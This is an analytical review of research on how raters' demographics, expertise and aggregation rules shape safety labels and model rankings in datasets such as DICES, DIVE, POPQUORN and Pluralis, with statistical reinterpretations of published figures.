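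The first case study compared raters' scores for the DIVE images with those of experts. Latine and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision area, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other raters. For sexual images, monotonic precision area was 0.34 for Latine raters and 0.45 for White raters, while weighted recall area was 0.62 and 0.64. A higher score from a Latine rater was therefore a less reliable sign that the experts would object.

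Black raters had the lowest values on both measures when the crowd served as the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines cover harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd overlooks. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the high GAI of Black raters on the same images. A low value does not necessarily mean that raters paid poor attention to severity, since the same raters had low values when compared with the crowd but not when compared with the experts.

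The other case study covered 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, and used the rest of the crowd as the reference. LGBTQ+ raters and raters who considered religion important both had lower monotonic precision area. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. One explanation the researchers give is that young people knew the slang on the websites the comments came from. But when the crowd is the reference, a group can also do well simply because its views are close to everyone else's.

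Mishra and colleagues say that nobody should use these measures to exclude groups with low values, and recommend choosing the most responsive raters from every group. But if the crowd is the reference, the most responsive members of a minority group are those whose judgments best match the crowd's. The resulting pool would include every group but leave out many of the people who disagree with the majority. Before dropping a rater with a low value, a developer would need to read the items that caused it and decide whether the rater misused the scale or saw a harm that others missed.

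## How much of the disagreement do demographics explain?

Two groups of raters can have clearly different averages and still overlap almost completely. Suppose 1,000 women call 35% of a set of conversations unsafe on average, and 1,000 men call 30% unsafe. In both groups, the percentage that each rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in ten million studies. Yet if these percentages are normally distributed, a randomly chosen woman is stricter than a randomly chosen man only 57% of the time, and gender explains about 1.5% of the variance in strictness.

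Disputes about demographics often conflate three questions that have separate answers here. On average, women label conversations unsafe five percentage points more often than men. Gender doesn't help predict a person's label, because the best guess for an unfamiliar conversation is "safe" whether the rater is a man or a woman. The choice of pool still affects the total, because replacing all the men with women would raise the overall share of unsafe labels from 32.5% to 35%.

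Reading the five-point gap as a fact about each woman would be an ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson described in 1950. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that White raters may be more likely on average to label African American Vernacular English as toxic, although this need not be true of any particular White rater. The reverse mistake is to see that a trait predicts individuals poorly and conclude that recruitment doesn't matter.

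### How a multilevel model works

A multilevel model estimates the effects of group traits, individual raters and items together. It assumes that an unseen score lies behind every verdict:

score = group traits + interactions + rater + item + noise

The rater answers "safe" if the score is below the lower of two cut-offs, "unsafe" if it is above the higher one, and "unsure" if it is in between.

The simplest version of the model includes only group traits and noise. Each trait gets a coefficient, such as the average difference between women and men. This version treats 350 verdicts from one strict woman as if 350 women had each given one.

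The item term accounts for some conversations being worse than others, so a group that happened to receive the worse ones doesn't look stricter than it is. The rater term accounts for people who are strict or lenient about everything. The model assumes that these personal tendencies follow a bell curve around the group's average. It estimates the width of that curve, which measures how much people with the same recorded traits differ from each other.

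Interaction terms let a combination of traits have its own effect. Without them, the modeled gap between women and men is the same in every ethnic group.

### A model of 101,286 verdicts

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* applies such a model to both DICES sets, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 rater-conversation pairs. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a rough prior assumption about each coefficient and updates it with the data. If the model and the prior are right, a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the coefficient's true value.

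The table compares the versions the researchers fitted. The predictive score estimates how well a version would predict verdicts it was not fitted to, summed over all verdicts. Scores closer to zero are better. Experts had graded the harm in about half of the conversations, from benign to extreme, and some versions use only those conversations.

| Terms in the model | Conversations | Predictive score | Variation captured by all terms |
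|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and item only | All | −56,412 | 0.588 |
| Plus traits | All | −47,374 | 0.604 |
| Plus traits and interactions | All | −47,349 | 0.604 |
| Rater and item only | Graded | −35,303 | 0.545 |
| Plus traits and harm | Graded | −26,554 | 0.550 |
| Plus traits, harm and interactions | Graded | −26,548 | 0.552 |
| Plus traits, harm and each rater's own response to harm | Graded | −26,514 | 0.552 |
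| All of these | Graded | −26,510 | 0.556 |

The large improvement in fit from adding traits is probably an artifact of missing data. Forty-four of the 252 raters did not report their ethnicity, and this kind of software normally drops such raters when ethnicity is added to the model. The fit score is a sum over verdicts, so it moves closer to zero when there are fewer of them. If those 44 raters gave an average number of verdicts, dropping them would by itself move the score from −56,412 to roughly −46,600.

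The later rows are easier to compare. On the graded conversations, adding interactions between ethnicity and other characteristics improved the score by 6, while letting each rater respond to harm in their own way improved it by about 40. Individual differences therefore improved prediction more than the interactions did. According to the paper, the models with and without interactions had roughly the same predictive power.

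### Differences between the groups

The next table gives the main coefficients from the version with traits but no interactions. The paper reports them as odds ratios, a name that doesn't fit this type of model, so the table puts them on the scale of the unseen score, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Raters (compared with) | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian (White) | +1.12 | 0.78 to 1.48 |
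| Indigenous (White) | +0.82 | 0.21 to 1.44 |
| Latine (White) | +0.25 | −0.12 to 0.62 |
| Black (White) | +0.13 | −0.24 to 0.53 |
| East Asian (White) | −0.64 | −1.01 to −0.27 |
| Women (men) | +0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 |

Older raters also called fewer conversations unsafe than younger ones. Among people with the same recorded traits, strictness had a standard deviation of 0.90, four times the gap between women and men. By these figures, a random woman is stricter than a random man about 57% of the time, as in the invented example. A random South Asian rater is stricter than a random White rater about 81% of the time, so race or ethnicity does help predict how strict an individual rater is.

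The South Asian gap is hard to explain, though. The model has no term for country, so its estimate combines raters in India and the United States. The gap also depended on which conversations people rated. When the researchers let it vary by phase of data collection, it was 0.24 among men in the first phase, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.69. It was about 1.2 higher in the third phase, which had only American raters and a larger share of harmful conversations.

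The main interaction the paper reports is between ethnicity and gender. White women were slightly stricter than White men, by 0.24, while East Asian women were more lenient than East Asian men, by about 0.52. The interval for the difference between these two gaps runs from −1.46 to −0.08. South Asian women appeared stricter than the separate effects of ethnicity and gender would suggest, but the interval for this effect includes zero.

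The model for all conversations has 35 interactions between ethnicity and gender, age or education. Only the interaction for East Asian women has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and chance alone would produce one or two such results. That estimate is based on the women among just 24 East Asian raters. The effect may be real, but it needs to be tested on a new sample of people before anyone uses it to decide whom to recruit.

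### Ten Indigenous raters

Two other interactions involve Indigenous raters. The model predicts that an Indigenous woman's chance of giving an "unsafe" verdict rises from 20% for a benign conversation to 53% for an extreme one, while a White woman's rises by only 11 points. The 95% interval for this difference in sensitivity runs from 0.03 to 0.43 on the score's scale, so it barely excludes zero.

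The paper also reports that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were especially strict. The estimate is large, at 1.14, but its interval runs from −0.23 to 2.75, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

Both results come from only ten raters. The category covers American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander raters, and the researchers acknowledge that it hides differences in language, culture and experience. Splitting ten people by education leaves five or fewer in at least one group, where one strict rater could produce the pattern. The model's wide intervals reflect some of this uncertainty, but they don't show whether these ten resemble other Indigenous people. The finding is a good reason to recruit more Indigenous raters, but it is too weak to support a description of how they judge.

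### What happens without a rater term

The Reddit comments that Pei and Jurgens studied are part of a larger dataset called POPQUORN. For other parts, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails and 459 answered reading-comprehension questions, again in samples that matched the American population. The table shows the estimated differences between groups. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05 in the original analysis.

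| Group (compared with) | Offensiveness, 1 to 5 | Politeness, 1 to 5 | Reading score, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (men) | −0.02 | −0.04* | −0.03* |
| Black (Asian) | +0.18* | +0.19* | −0.09* |
| Hispanic (Asian) | −0.41* | +0.06 | −0.15* |
| White (Asian) | −0.10* | +0.06* | −0.06* |
| Aged 60–64 (18–25) | +0.31* | +0.25* | 0.00 |
| Graduate degree (high school) | +0.05 | −0.14* | +0.06* |

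The effects of demographics depend on the task. People with degrees rated the same emails as less polite than people without degrees did, but education had no clear link to offensiveness ratings. Reading comprehension questions have right answers, so the gaps there are in performance, not opinion, and Pei and Jurgens connect them with unequal access to education. Black raters gave higher scores than Asian raters for both offensiveness and politeness. Because a high score is unfavorable for offensiveness but favorable for politeness, part of this difference could come from a tendency to choose higher numbers, although different people did the two tasks.

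These regressions had a term for each item but none for each rater. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) refitted the offensiveness regression with both. The gap between Black and Asian raters stayed almost the same, at 0.19, but its standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, rose from 0.045 to 0.160, and the p-value rose from 0.00004 to 0.24. The estimates changed little, but none of the traits remained significant, so the evidence for demographic differences was much weaker than it had seemed.

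The gap of 0.29 between Black and White raters may be better supported than the refitted results suggest. Those results compare each ethnic group with Asian raters, who are few in a representative sample, so they don't directly test this gap. If about 30 raters were Black and 180 were White, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.11 and a p-value near 0.01. This rough calculation doesn't adjust for the number of traits tested.

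Some of the politeness results might also remain significant. If their standard errors grew by the same factor of about 3.5, the gap between college graduates and people with a high-school education would still be significant, but the gap between Black and Asian raters would not.

### Shares of the variance

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) tried to express the influence of demographics as a single percentage. The data were English and Spanish tweets, each judged sexist or not by six people. Using a multilevel model, the paper attributed 92% of the variance to the tweets and concluded that demographics accounted for the other 8%.

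The published variances don't support this division. A model for yes-or-no answers also contains noise with a fixed variance of about 3.29, and including it gives the following shares.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 79% |
| Individual rater | 5.54 | 13% |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Noise | 3.29 | 8% |

The 92% is the sum of the first three rows. The remaining 8% is noise, not a measure of demographics, because the calculation leaves out the demographic coefficients. The largest of these, for raters who lived in Africa, was −2.87. Even if half the raters had lived there, a gap of that size would account for less than 5% of the total variance. The broader conclusion that content mattered far more than demographics is therefore probably right.

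In the study's plain regression, women differed significantly from men, and people aged 23 to 45 differed significantly from younger people. Neither difference was significant in the multilevel model, which added rater and item terms. In that model, Latino raters, people with only a high-school education and people in Africa still labelled significantly fewer tweets as sexist than their comparison groups.

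In the DICES model with only rater and item terms, the published figures imply that conversations (the items) account for about 32% of the variance, raters for 28% and noise for 40%. These shares don't carry over to other datasets. Items will account for more of the variance in a dataset that mixes blatant insults with harmless remarks than in a dataset of borderline cases.

In a model without demographic traits, the rater share also limits how much of the disagreement those traits can explain through their average effect across items, because a trait belongs to the rater. It doesn't limit the effect of a trait that matters only for certain items. If Black raters are stricter than other raters only about racist jokes, most of that difference ends up in the noise.

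### Predicting a person's labels

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help predict how individuals label. They trained a language model on 111,780 labels that 5,002 people had given to online comments, with a separate final layer for each rater to learn that person's labeling habits. They then added layers shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. In a third version, they kept these layers but assigned raters to groups at random, to check whether any gain came just from making the model larger.

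Using the annotators' real demographic groups did not improve the predictions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, predictions for women scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. The scores for men were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference was statistically significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

However, the model had already seen an average of about 17 labels from each person. The experiment therefore shows that demographics add little when a model already has a person's own labels, but it doesn't show how useful they are for someone whose labels the model hasn't seen. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that they tested one trait at a time and used a broad notion of toxicity. They expect demographic groups to matter more for comments about those groups.

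The later *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result with larger language models. Training them with raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions of individual ratings, but training them on each rater's own annotations helped by a relatively large margin.

### A model that benefits from groups

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for demographics as predictors. Its system receives a text, a code for the rater and codes for their traits. A selector passes these to two or three small networks from a larger set and combines their predictions. This lets different networks specialise in different groups, or in different views within a group.

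Xu and colleagues compared it with five other systems on five datasets, measuring the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. On the toxicity comments that Orlikowski and colleagues also used, it was the most accurate for every demographic group. It was also the most accurate for most groups on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and on a new set of ratings of how doctors talk to patients. On the smaller DICES dataset, it did worse than a fine-tuned language model, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the weak link between demographics and ratings in that dataset.

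These results are hard to attribute to demographics alone, because the system also uses each rater's identity, and the published comparisons don't include a version without the demographic traits. The measure of how strongly demographics relate to ratings is also rough. It uses the size of regression coefficients, which tend to be smaller for DICES because its scale has three points instead of five.

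Both sets of findings could be right, because traits may be useful when a rater has no earlier labels and redundant once those labels are available. In the toxicity test, only 40% of raters appeared in both the training data and the test data, so the system had no earlier labels for many people. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) had proposed using traits as a starting estimate for raters with few labels.

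### Do the same effects appear twice?

Maurer and colleagues looked for effects that hold up across four datasets of offensive or hateful language. Their models included the raters' traits and attitudes, measures of the text (up to 327 before filtering), and interactions between the two. They used a prior that pushes small or uncertain coefficients towards zero, and counted an effect as surviving if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

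In the POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech datasets, no rater trait remained in the analysis as an effect on its own. Most of the effects that remained concerned the words in the comment, such as insults and negative language. Some traits mattered in combination with the text. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In the hate-speech data, older conservatives gave lower scores than younger ones, while the reverse was true among liberals.

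For D3code, the researchers randomly divided the raters into two halves with similar backgrounds and fitted the same model to each. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both. Those that appeared in only one may still be real. Even if every effect were real, if each half of the data had a 50% chance of detecting it, about half of the effects found in one would be missing from the other. The researchers' cautious prior makes such misses more likely. An auditor should still hesitate to act on an interaction that appeared in only one sample.

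One surviving effect was an accident of which raters were assigned to which comments. Hindu raters seemed to give lower hate scores to comments with many misspellings and slang words. Maurer and colleagues read these comments and found that more of the raters assigned to them happened to be Hindu, and that these raters mostly judged the comments not hateful.

### Attitudes, experience and language

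A gap between demographic groups may come from something that demographic traits only partly track. In D3code, the only rater characteristic that held up on its own in both halves was how much a person valued care, meaning protecting vulnerable people from harm. Maurer and colleagues summarise a survey-based study of toxic posts in which more conservative raters gave lower toxicity scores to anti-Black statements and higher ones to posts in African American English. A single measure of a rater's general strictness would not capture this pattern, because the two differences go in opposite directions.

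Attitudes can also be so close to the label that they explain little. Maurer and colleagues divided the toxicity comments into subsets and found that only two rater characteristics mattered in all three they analysed: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater wanted it removed. Someone who wants a comment removed will usually call it toxic, so these answers nearly repeat the toxicity rating.

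Experience of abuse may also explain some of the disagreement. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* recounts an earlier analysis of 17,280 raters, in which LGBTQ+ people were more likely to call posts toxic, but people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to. Familiarity might dull a person's reaction, or people who spend time on websites where abuse is common might have been more tolerant to begin with. Ratings collected at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

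Language is a plausible explanation for some gaps between countries, because raters can't object to an insult they don't understand. In the Wikipedia comments studied by Liu and colleagues, native English speakers labelled 16.9% of comments toxic, compared with 11.8% for other raters. This gap was larger than the one between women (16.4%) and men (12.1%). In the sexism data, only 24% of the people who labelled English tweets came from English-speaking countries, whereas 64% of those who labelled Spanish tweets came from Spanish-speaking countries. Some of the difference for raters in Africa could therefore reflect how well they knew the language or its slang.

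Attitudes and experience can be part of the reason demographic groups label data differently. If people learn to recognise racist remarks by hearing them aimed at them, experience explains why racial groups differ. A regression that includes experience will then show a smaller effect of race, even though the groups' labels differ just as much. An auditor who wants to know why groups differ should include attitudes and experience in the model. To find out whether a pool of White raters would label the data differently from a pool of Black raters, the auditor should compare their labels without adjusting for attitudes that may result from race.

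How much demographics matter also depends on the item. In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the example to make a point. But a 34-point gap on one conversation is compatible with the small average difference between Black and White raters across the whole dataset.

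### When a weak predictor changes the aggregate

Even a small difference between groups can decide a majority vote when there are many raters and opinion is closely split. Suppose 47.5% of men and 52.5% of women would call a particular answer unsafe. With five raters, the chance of an unsafe majority is 45% if all are men and 55% if all are women, so the result still depends mostly on which individuals take part. With 1,001 raters, the chances are about 6% and 94%, because adding raters averages out individual differences but not the difference between the groups.

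If 20% of men and 25% of women object to an answer, the gap is again five points, but the majority in a large pool of either group will label the answer safe. A score that reports the percentage of raters who object would still be five points higher for women than for men.

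## Do safety verdicts change with who rates?

A small panel's verdict on a contested item can depend heavily on who is on the panel. In the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", 61 of the 104 raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Based on the percentages in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, 9 of the 25 White raters and 16 of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe.

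Suppose a developer had picked three of the 25 White raters at random and taken a majority vote. Of the 2,300 possible combinations, 660 include at least two people who called the reply unsafe, so the chance of an "unsafe" verdict is 660/2,300, or 0.29. The table gives the same calculation for other panels.

| Panel drawn from | Chance of "unsafe" with three raters | With five raters |
|---|---|---|
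| White raters | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Black raters | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| All 104 raters | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Going from three raters to five pushes the two groups' verdicts further apart.

The 34-point gap between the two groups is based on only 48 people, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 60 points. Among 350 conversations, a few would show a large gap by chance, so one conversation chosen as an illustration can't show how often such gaps occur.

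A group's overall strictness is also a poor predictor of how it will rate a single conversation. Across DICES, older raters called fewer conversations unsafe than younger raters did. But 67% of raters in Generation X or older objected to this conversation, compared with 55% of Generation Z. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Flipping the label on this conversation would change the chatbot's unsafe rate on the 350 conversations by only 0.3 percentage points. All the conversations came from one chatbot, so DICES can't show whether a different pool of raters would rank several chatbots differently.

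### Experts against the crowd

Expertise changed far more labels in DICES. Every conversation in the smaller set also has a gold label from Google's in-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One expert gave the label and a pool of five checked it. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. This includes 30% that only the experts called unsafe and 4% that only the crowd did.

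The chatbot's overall unsafe rate is therefore 26 points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's. These figures imply that agreement between the experts and the crowd, corrected for chance, was at most about 0.36, whatever share of the conversations the experts called unsafe. By a comparable measure, agreement between White raters' most popular labels and everyone else's was 0.55, the lowest for any ethnic group. Verdicts on these conversations thus differed more by expertise than by ethnicity.

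Part of the gap may come from the majority rule. If 45 of the 104 raters object to a reply, the majority label is still "safe", though a cautious expert might well agree with the 45. Labeling a reply unsafe whenever at least a third of the crowd objected would probably match the experts more often. The size of the gap also depends on the sample. The researchers picked roughly equal numbers of conversations with safe and unsafe labels, all from attempts to provoke the chatbot. Experts and crowd would disagree less in ordinary use, where most replies are harmless.

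### Majority labels and ethnicity

In the sentiment data studied by Prabhakaran and colleagues, White raters agreed with the majority label slightly more (0.42) than Black raters did (0.37). But the raters were judging sentiment, not safety, and the researchers had reduced the five-point scale to two labels.

Each text had only about four ratings, so each rater's own label helped decide the majority label it was compared with. If most raters in the pool were White, their votes would usually outnumber the rest. The gap may therefore reflect the make-up of this pool, and a different mix of raters might narrow or reverse it. The result shows whose views a label represents, but the researchers did not recompute the labels from Black raters alone or score any model against them, so it doesn't show that a safety verdict changed.

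### How DIVE tested generated images

Rastogi and colleagues took DIVE's AI-generated images from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for innocent-sounding prompts that made image generators produce something harmful. The prompts include "beautiful secretary" and "a group of typical scientists". The final set has 450 images tagged for bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence.

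Each image already had six verdicts. One came from its submitter, who by definition considered it unsafe, and five came from policy raters trained in written safety guidelines. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images on which these verdicts were split. All six verdicts were "unsafe" for 44% of images in the source collection, but for under 6% in DIVE.

The raters recruited for DIVE all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed to see harmful content. Each person rated about 50 images, plus five harmless ones that served as attention checks. After filtering, each image had about 32 ratings, roughly 16 from each gender and six from each ethnic group.

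### Which groups gave higher harm scores

Raters gave each image two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful they found it and one for how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table shows the average scores over the whole dataset.

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
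| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latine | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The overall score for the same images depends on who rates them. It is 0.43 points higher with Black raters than with White raters, and 0.23 points higher with women than with men. The published tests don't account for differences between individual raters, but the gaps look too large to be chance. Even if raters' individual averages had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, each gap would be around four times its standard error. The three age bands had almost identical averages.

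The gaps between groups also depend on how the question is worded. When raters estimated other people's reactions, the gap between Black and White raters fell to 0.20 and the gap between women and men fell to 0.09. White raters and men seem to have known that some images would bother others more than themselves. A developer who asked only about other people's reactions would see less difference between groups.

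### How many verdicts flipped

To imitate an ordinary evaluation, Rastogi and colleagues drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated the draw 100 times. Each time, they averaged the two sets separately, and a set's verdict was unsafe if its average passed a threshold. An image counted as a likely flip if, in at least half of the draws, the group's verdict was unsafe and the others' was safe.

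South Asian, Latine and Black raters each likely flipped the verdict from pass to flag on 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images, or 5% to 6%. White raters instead passed 17 bias images that the others flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each of the three content types, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. Generation Z raters flagged more bias images than older raters, but age made little difference for sexual or violent images.

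The counts for ethnic groups are less reliable than 100 repetitions would imply. Each image has only about six ratings from an ethnic group, so each draw of five uses nearly all of them. The repetitions therefore test whether the verdict is stable among those six people, not whether six others would agree. Some verdicts would flip even if all groups held the same views, and the simulation can't show how many because it has no comparison with random groups of the same size.

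The evidence on gender is stronger because it uses more ratings per image and because chance would produce about as many images flagged only by men as only by women.

The choice of split images also makes flips more common than they would be in a typical test set. It is less clear how much more common, since demographic groups varied widely even in their ratings of images on which experts were unanimous (*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, 2024).

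The images came from several generators, including models in the Stable Diffusion and DALL-E families. Rastogi and colleagues don't report results for each generator, so DIVE shows that the overall score and some individual verdicts depend on the raters, but not whether the ranking of the generators does too.

### Policy raters, classifiers and bias

The majority of the policy raters called 24% of the DIVE images unsafe. Two automatic safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, flagged 25% and 34%. Rastogi and colleagues compared the policy raters and both classifiers with the crowd's most common score for each image. All three missed many of the bias images that the crowd considered harmful. All three did better on sexual images, and the policy raters and LlavaGuard also did better on violent ones. The researchers conclude that current evaluations may miss harms that a diverse crowd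 is better at catching.

In DICES, by contrast, the experts were much stricter than the crowd. One likely reason for the difference is how the researchers chose the images for DIVE. When several images were equally contested, they preferred those that the submitter had called unsafe and most policy raters had called safe. By the published counts, the policy raters' majority vote was "unsafe" for about 53% of the source collection but 24% of DIVE, so the lower rate largely reflects the selection. The crowd's score also used the higher of each rater's two answers, which makes the crowd look stricter.

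It is still plausible that policy raters overlook bias, because recognising a stereotype often takes cultural knowledge that written guidelines don't supply. But DIVE can't measure how much they overlook in normal work. It also has no demographic records for these raters, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from their training and how much from their demographics.

### From images to text

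DIVE's raters saw each image together with its prompt, so the study can't separate their reactions to the image from their reactions to the prompt. Images can also shock people in ways that text doesn't. The findings need to be tested on text before anyone applies them to a chatbot.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 written prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers too favoured borderline cases when choosing prompts. The content of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

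Men gave lower harm ratings than women, as in DIVE. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while more educated and more liberal raters gave lower ratings. Ethnicity had no detectable effect on its own, though it slightly changed how heavily raters weighed child harm. In DICES, the estimated average difference between Black and White raters was too small to distinguish from zero. These text results give some support to the direction of the gender gap in DIVE, but the large gap between Black and White raters in DIVE may be specific to its images.

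Even annotator traits that explain little of the variance in ratings can shift the average. But Li and colleagues collected ratings of prompts rather than of models' answers, so their data can't be used to test whether a model's safety score would change with the raters.

### Training on one group's ratings

The closest experiment on a model's overall safety varied who rated the training data, not who judged the resulting model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,761 chatbot responses on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men found the responses less toxic than women did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on women's toxicity ratings and, separately, on an equal number of men's.

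The versions trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity. This difference is statistically significant but small, about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from fine-tuning on all the ratings.

The aggregation rule had a larger effect than gender. Training on majority labels lowered toxicity by 0.158, which is 0.084 less than training on all the individual ratings. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples, but that doesn't explain the whole gain, because averaging the ratings into one label per response lowered toxicity by nearly as much, 0.229.

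A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of every version. Its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time. Women and men never rated the finished models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two groups would have judged them differently.

### Safety and culture in six countries

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde et al., 2026) compares models across Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Local teams wrote the 6,448 prompts, each of which pairs a short text with an image. A user might ask "Should I gift this?" beside a picture of a clock. The gift is physically harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as one for attending a funeral, so telling the user to go ahead would be safe but culturally inappropriate. Telling a user to pack an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore would be unsafe, because importing one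 is illegal there.

Three people from the country in question rated each response in a sample, judging safety and cultural appropriateness separately. The pools were small and differed in kind:

- India had 12 raters, four for each of three languages.
- Singapore had nine Malay speakers and six Tamil speakers, with no group for the country's Chinese majority.
- In Korea, nine recruited raters handled the English prompts, while nine of the project's own researchers handled the Korean ones.
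- Pakistan and Bangladesh each had three volunteers, and one of the Pakistani volunteers was an author of the paper.
- Taiwan also used volunteers, and the team did not collect detailed demographic data about them.

Agreement within the pools, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. High agreement among three volunteers who trained together shows that they applied the instructions similarly, but it is weak evidence of opinion in a country like Bangladesh, which has more than 170 million people.

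### A ranking that changes by country

Parrish and colleagues used the human ratings to develop an automatic judge made up of a group of language models. They then used it to score three unnamed AI models. The table shows the safety scores for English prompts, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Country | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
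| Korea | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Pakistan | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Singapore | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Taiwan | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

At first sight, the models' ranking depends on which country's standards apply. Model B did better than model A in India, Singapore and Taiwan, but worse in Korea and Pakistan. Model C came last in most countries but tied for first in Pakistan.

However, these scores appear to be based on only about 17 to 31 responses per model in each country. In Korea, the difference between A and B is three unsafe responses versus six out of 30, which could easily be chance. The Korean-language prompts show a difference in the same direction, with scores of 0.13 and 0.24 on about 75 responses each. But many of those prompts are rewordings of the same ideas, so they provide less evidence than 75 separate prompts would.

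Each model also answered each prompt only once. In a pilot, models answered the same prompts three times, and all three answers got the same safety label for 80% of the Korean prompts. Another run could therefore change the scores noticeably.

The automatic judge adds more uncertainty. For models with few violations, it missed 61% to 68% of the violations that human raters found. So the ranking of two fairly safe models depends on which third or so of their violations the judge happens to catch. Parrish and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they did not set out to build a competitive leaderboard.

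Even with precise scores, Pluralis couldn't isolate the effect of the raters, because the prompts, laws and raters all differ between countries. Separating these effects would require raters from several countries to judge the same responses. In some cases their verdicts would reflect knowledge more than values, since a rater who has never heard of Singapore's ban would have no reason to object to the e-cigarette.

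The criterion the judge applied made a more consistent difference. All three models scored worse on cultural appropriateness than on safety in every country and language. On English prompts from Pakistan, model A scored a perfect 0.00 for safety but 0.41 for appropriateness. On those prompts, it did better than model B on safety but worse on appropriateness. A benchmark that counts an insult to local custom as a safety failure will give different results from one that doesn't, whoever the raters are.

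### When a different pool would reorder models

A stricter pool of raters can leave the ranking of models unchanged, for example by adding five percentage points to every model's unsafe rate. The ranking changes only if the models fail in different ways and the pools disagree about those kinds of failure.

Suppose two image generators each answer 1,000 prompts. Generator A produces 80 violent images that every rater calls unsafe and 60 images that show ethnic stereotypes. Generator B produces 100 of the violent images and 20 of the stereotyped ones. Raters who don't object to the stereotypes give A an unsafe rate of 8% and B a rate of 10%, so A looks safer. Raters who object to all of them give A 14% and B 12%, so B looks safer. Real groups rarely differ this much. Based on the DIVE simulation, changing the raters' ethnic group would flip the verdict on roughly one in twenty contested bias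 images, so the ranking would be likely to reverse only between models with nearly equal scores.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), another benchmark built around individual countries, reports 1,000 simulations in which the researchers randomly flipped some of an automatic judge's labels. The rankings hardly changed, with average correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. But these simulations can't show whether verdicts depend on who rates, because random flips affect all models in much the same way, whereas a group that objects to stereotypes would penalise the models that produce them. The paper notes that the simulations don't rule out systematic bias.

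Other choices in an evaluation can change a score much more than the differences between rater groups found so far. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), researchers gave an automatic judge 12 differently worded sets of instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The spread across 12 versions is naturally wider than the difference between two groups, but an auditor who compares rater groups should still make sure that they all follow exactly the same instructions.

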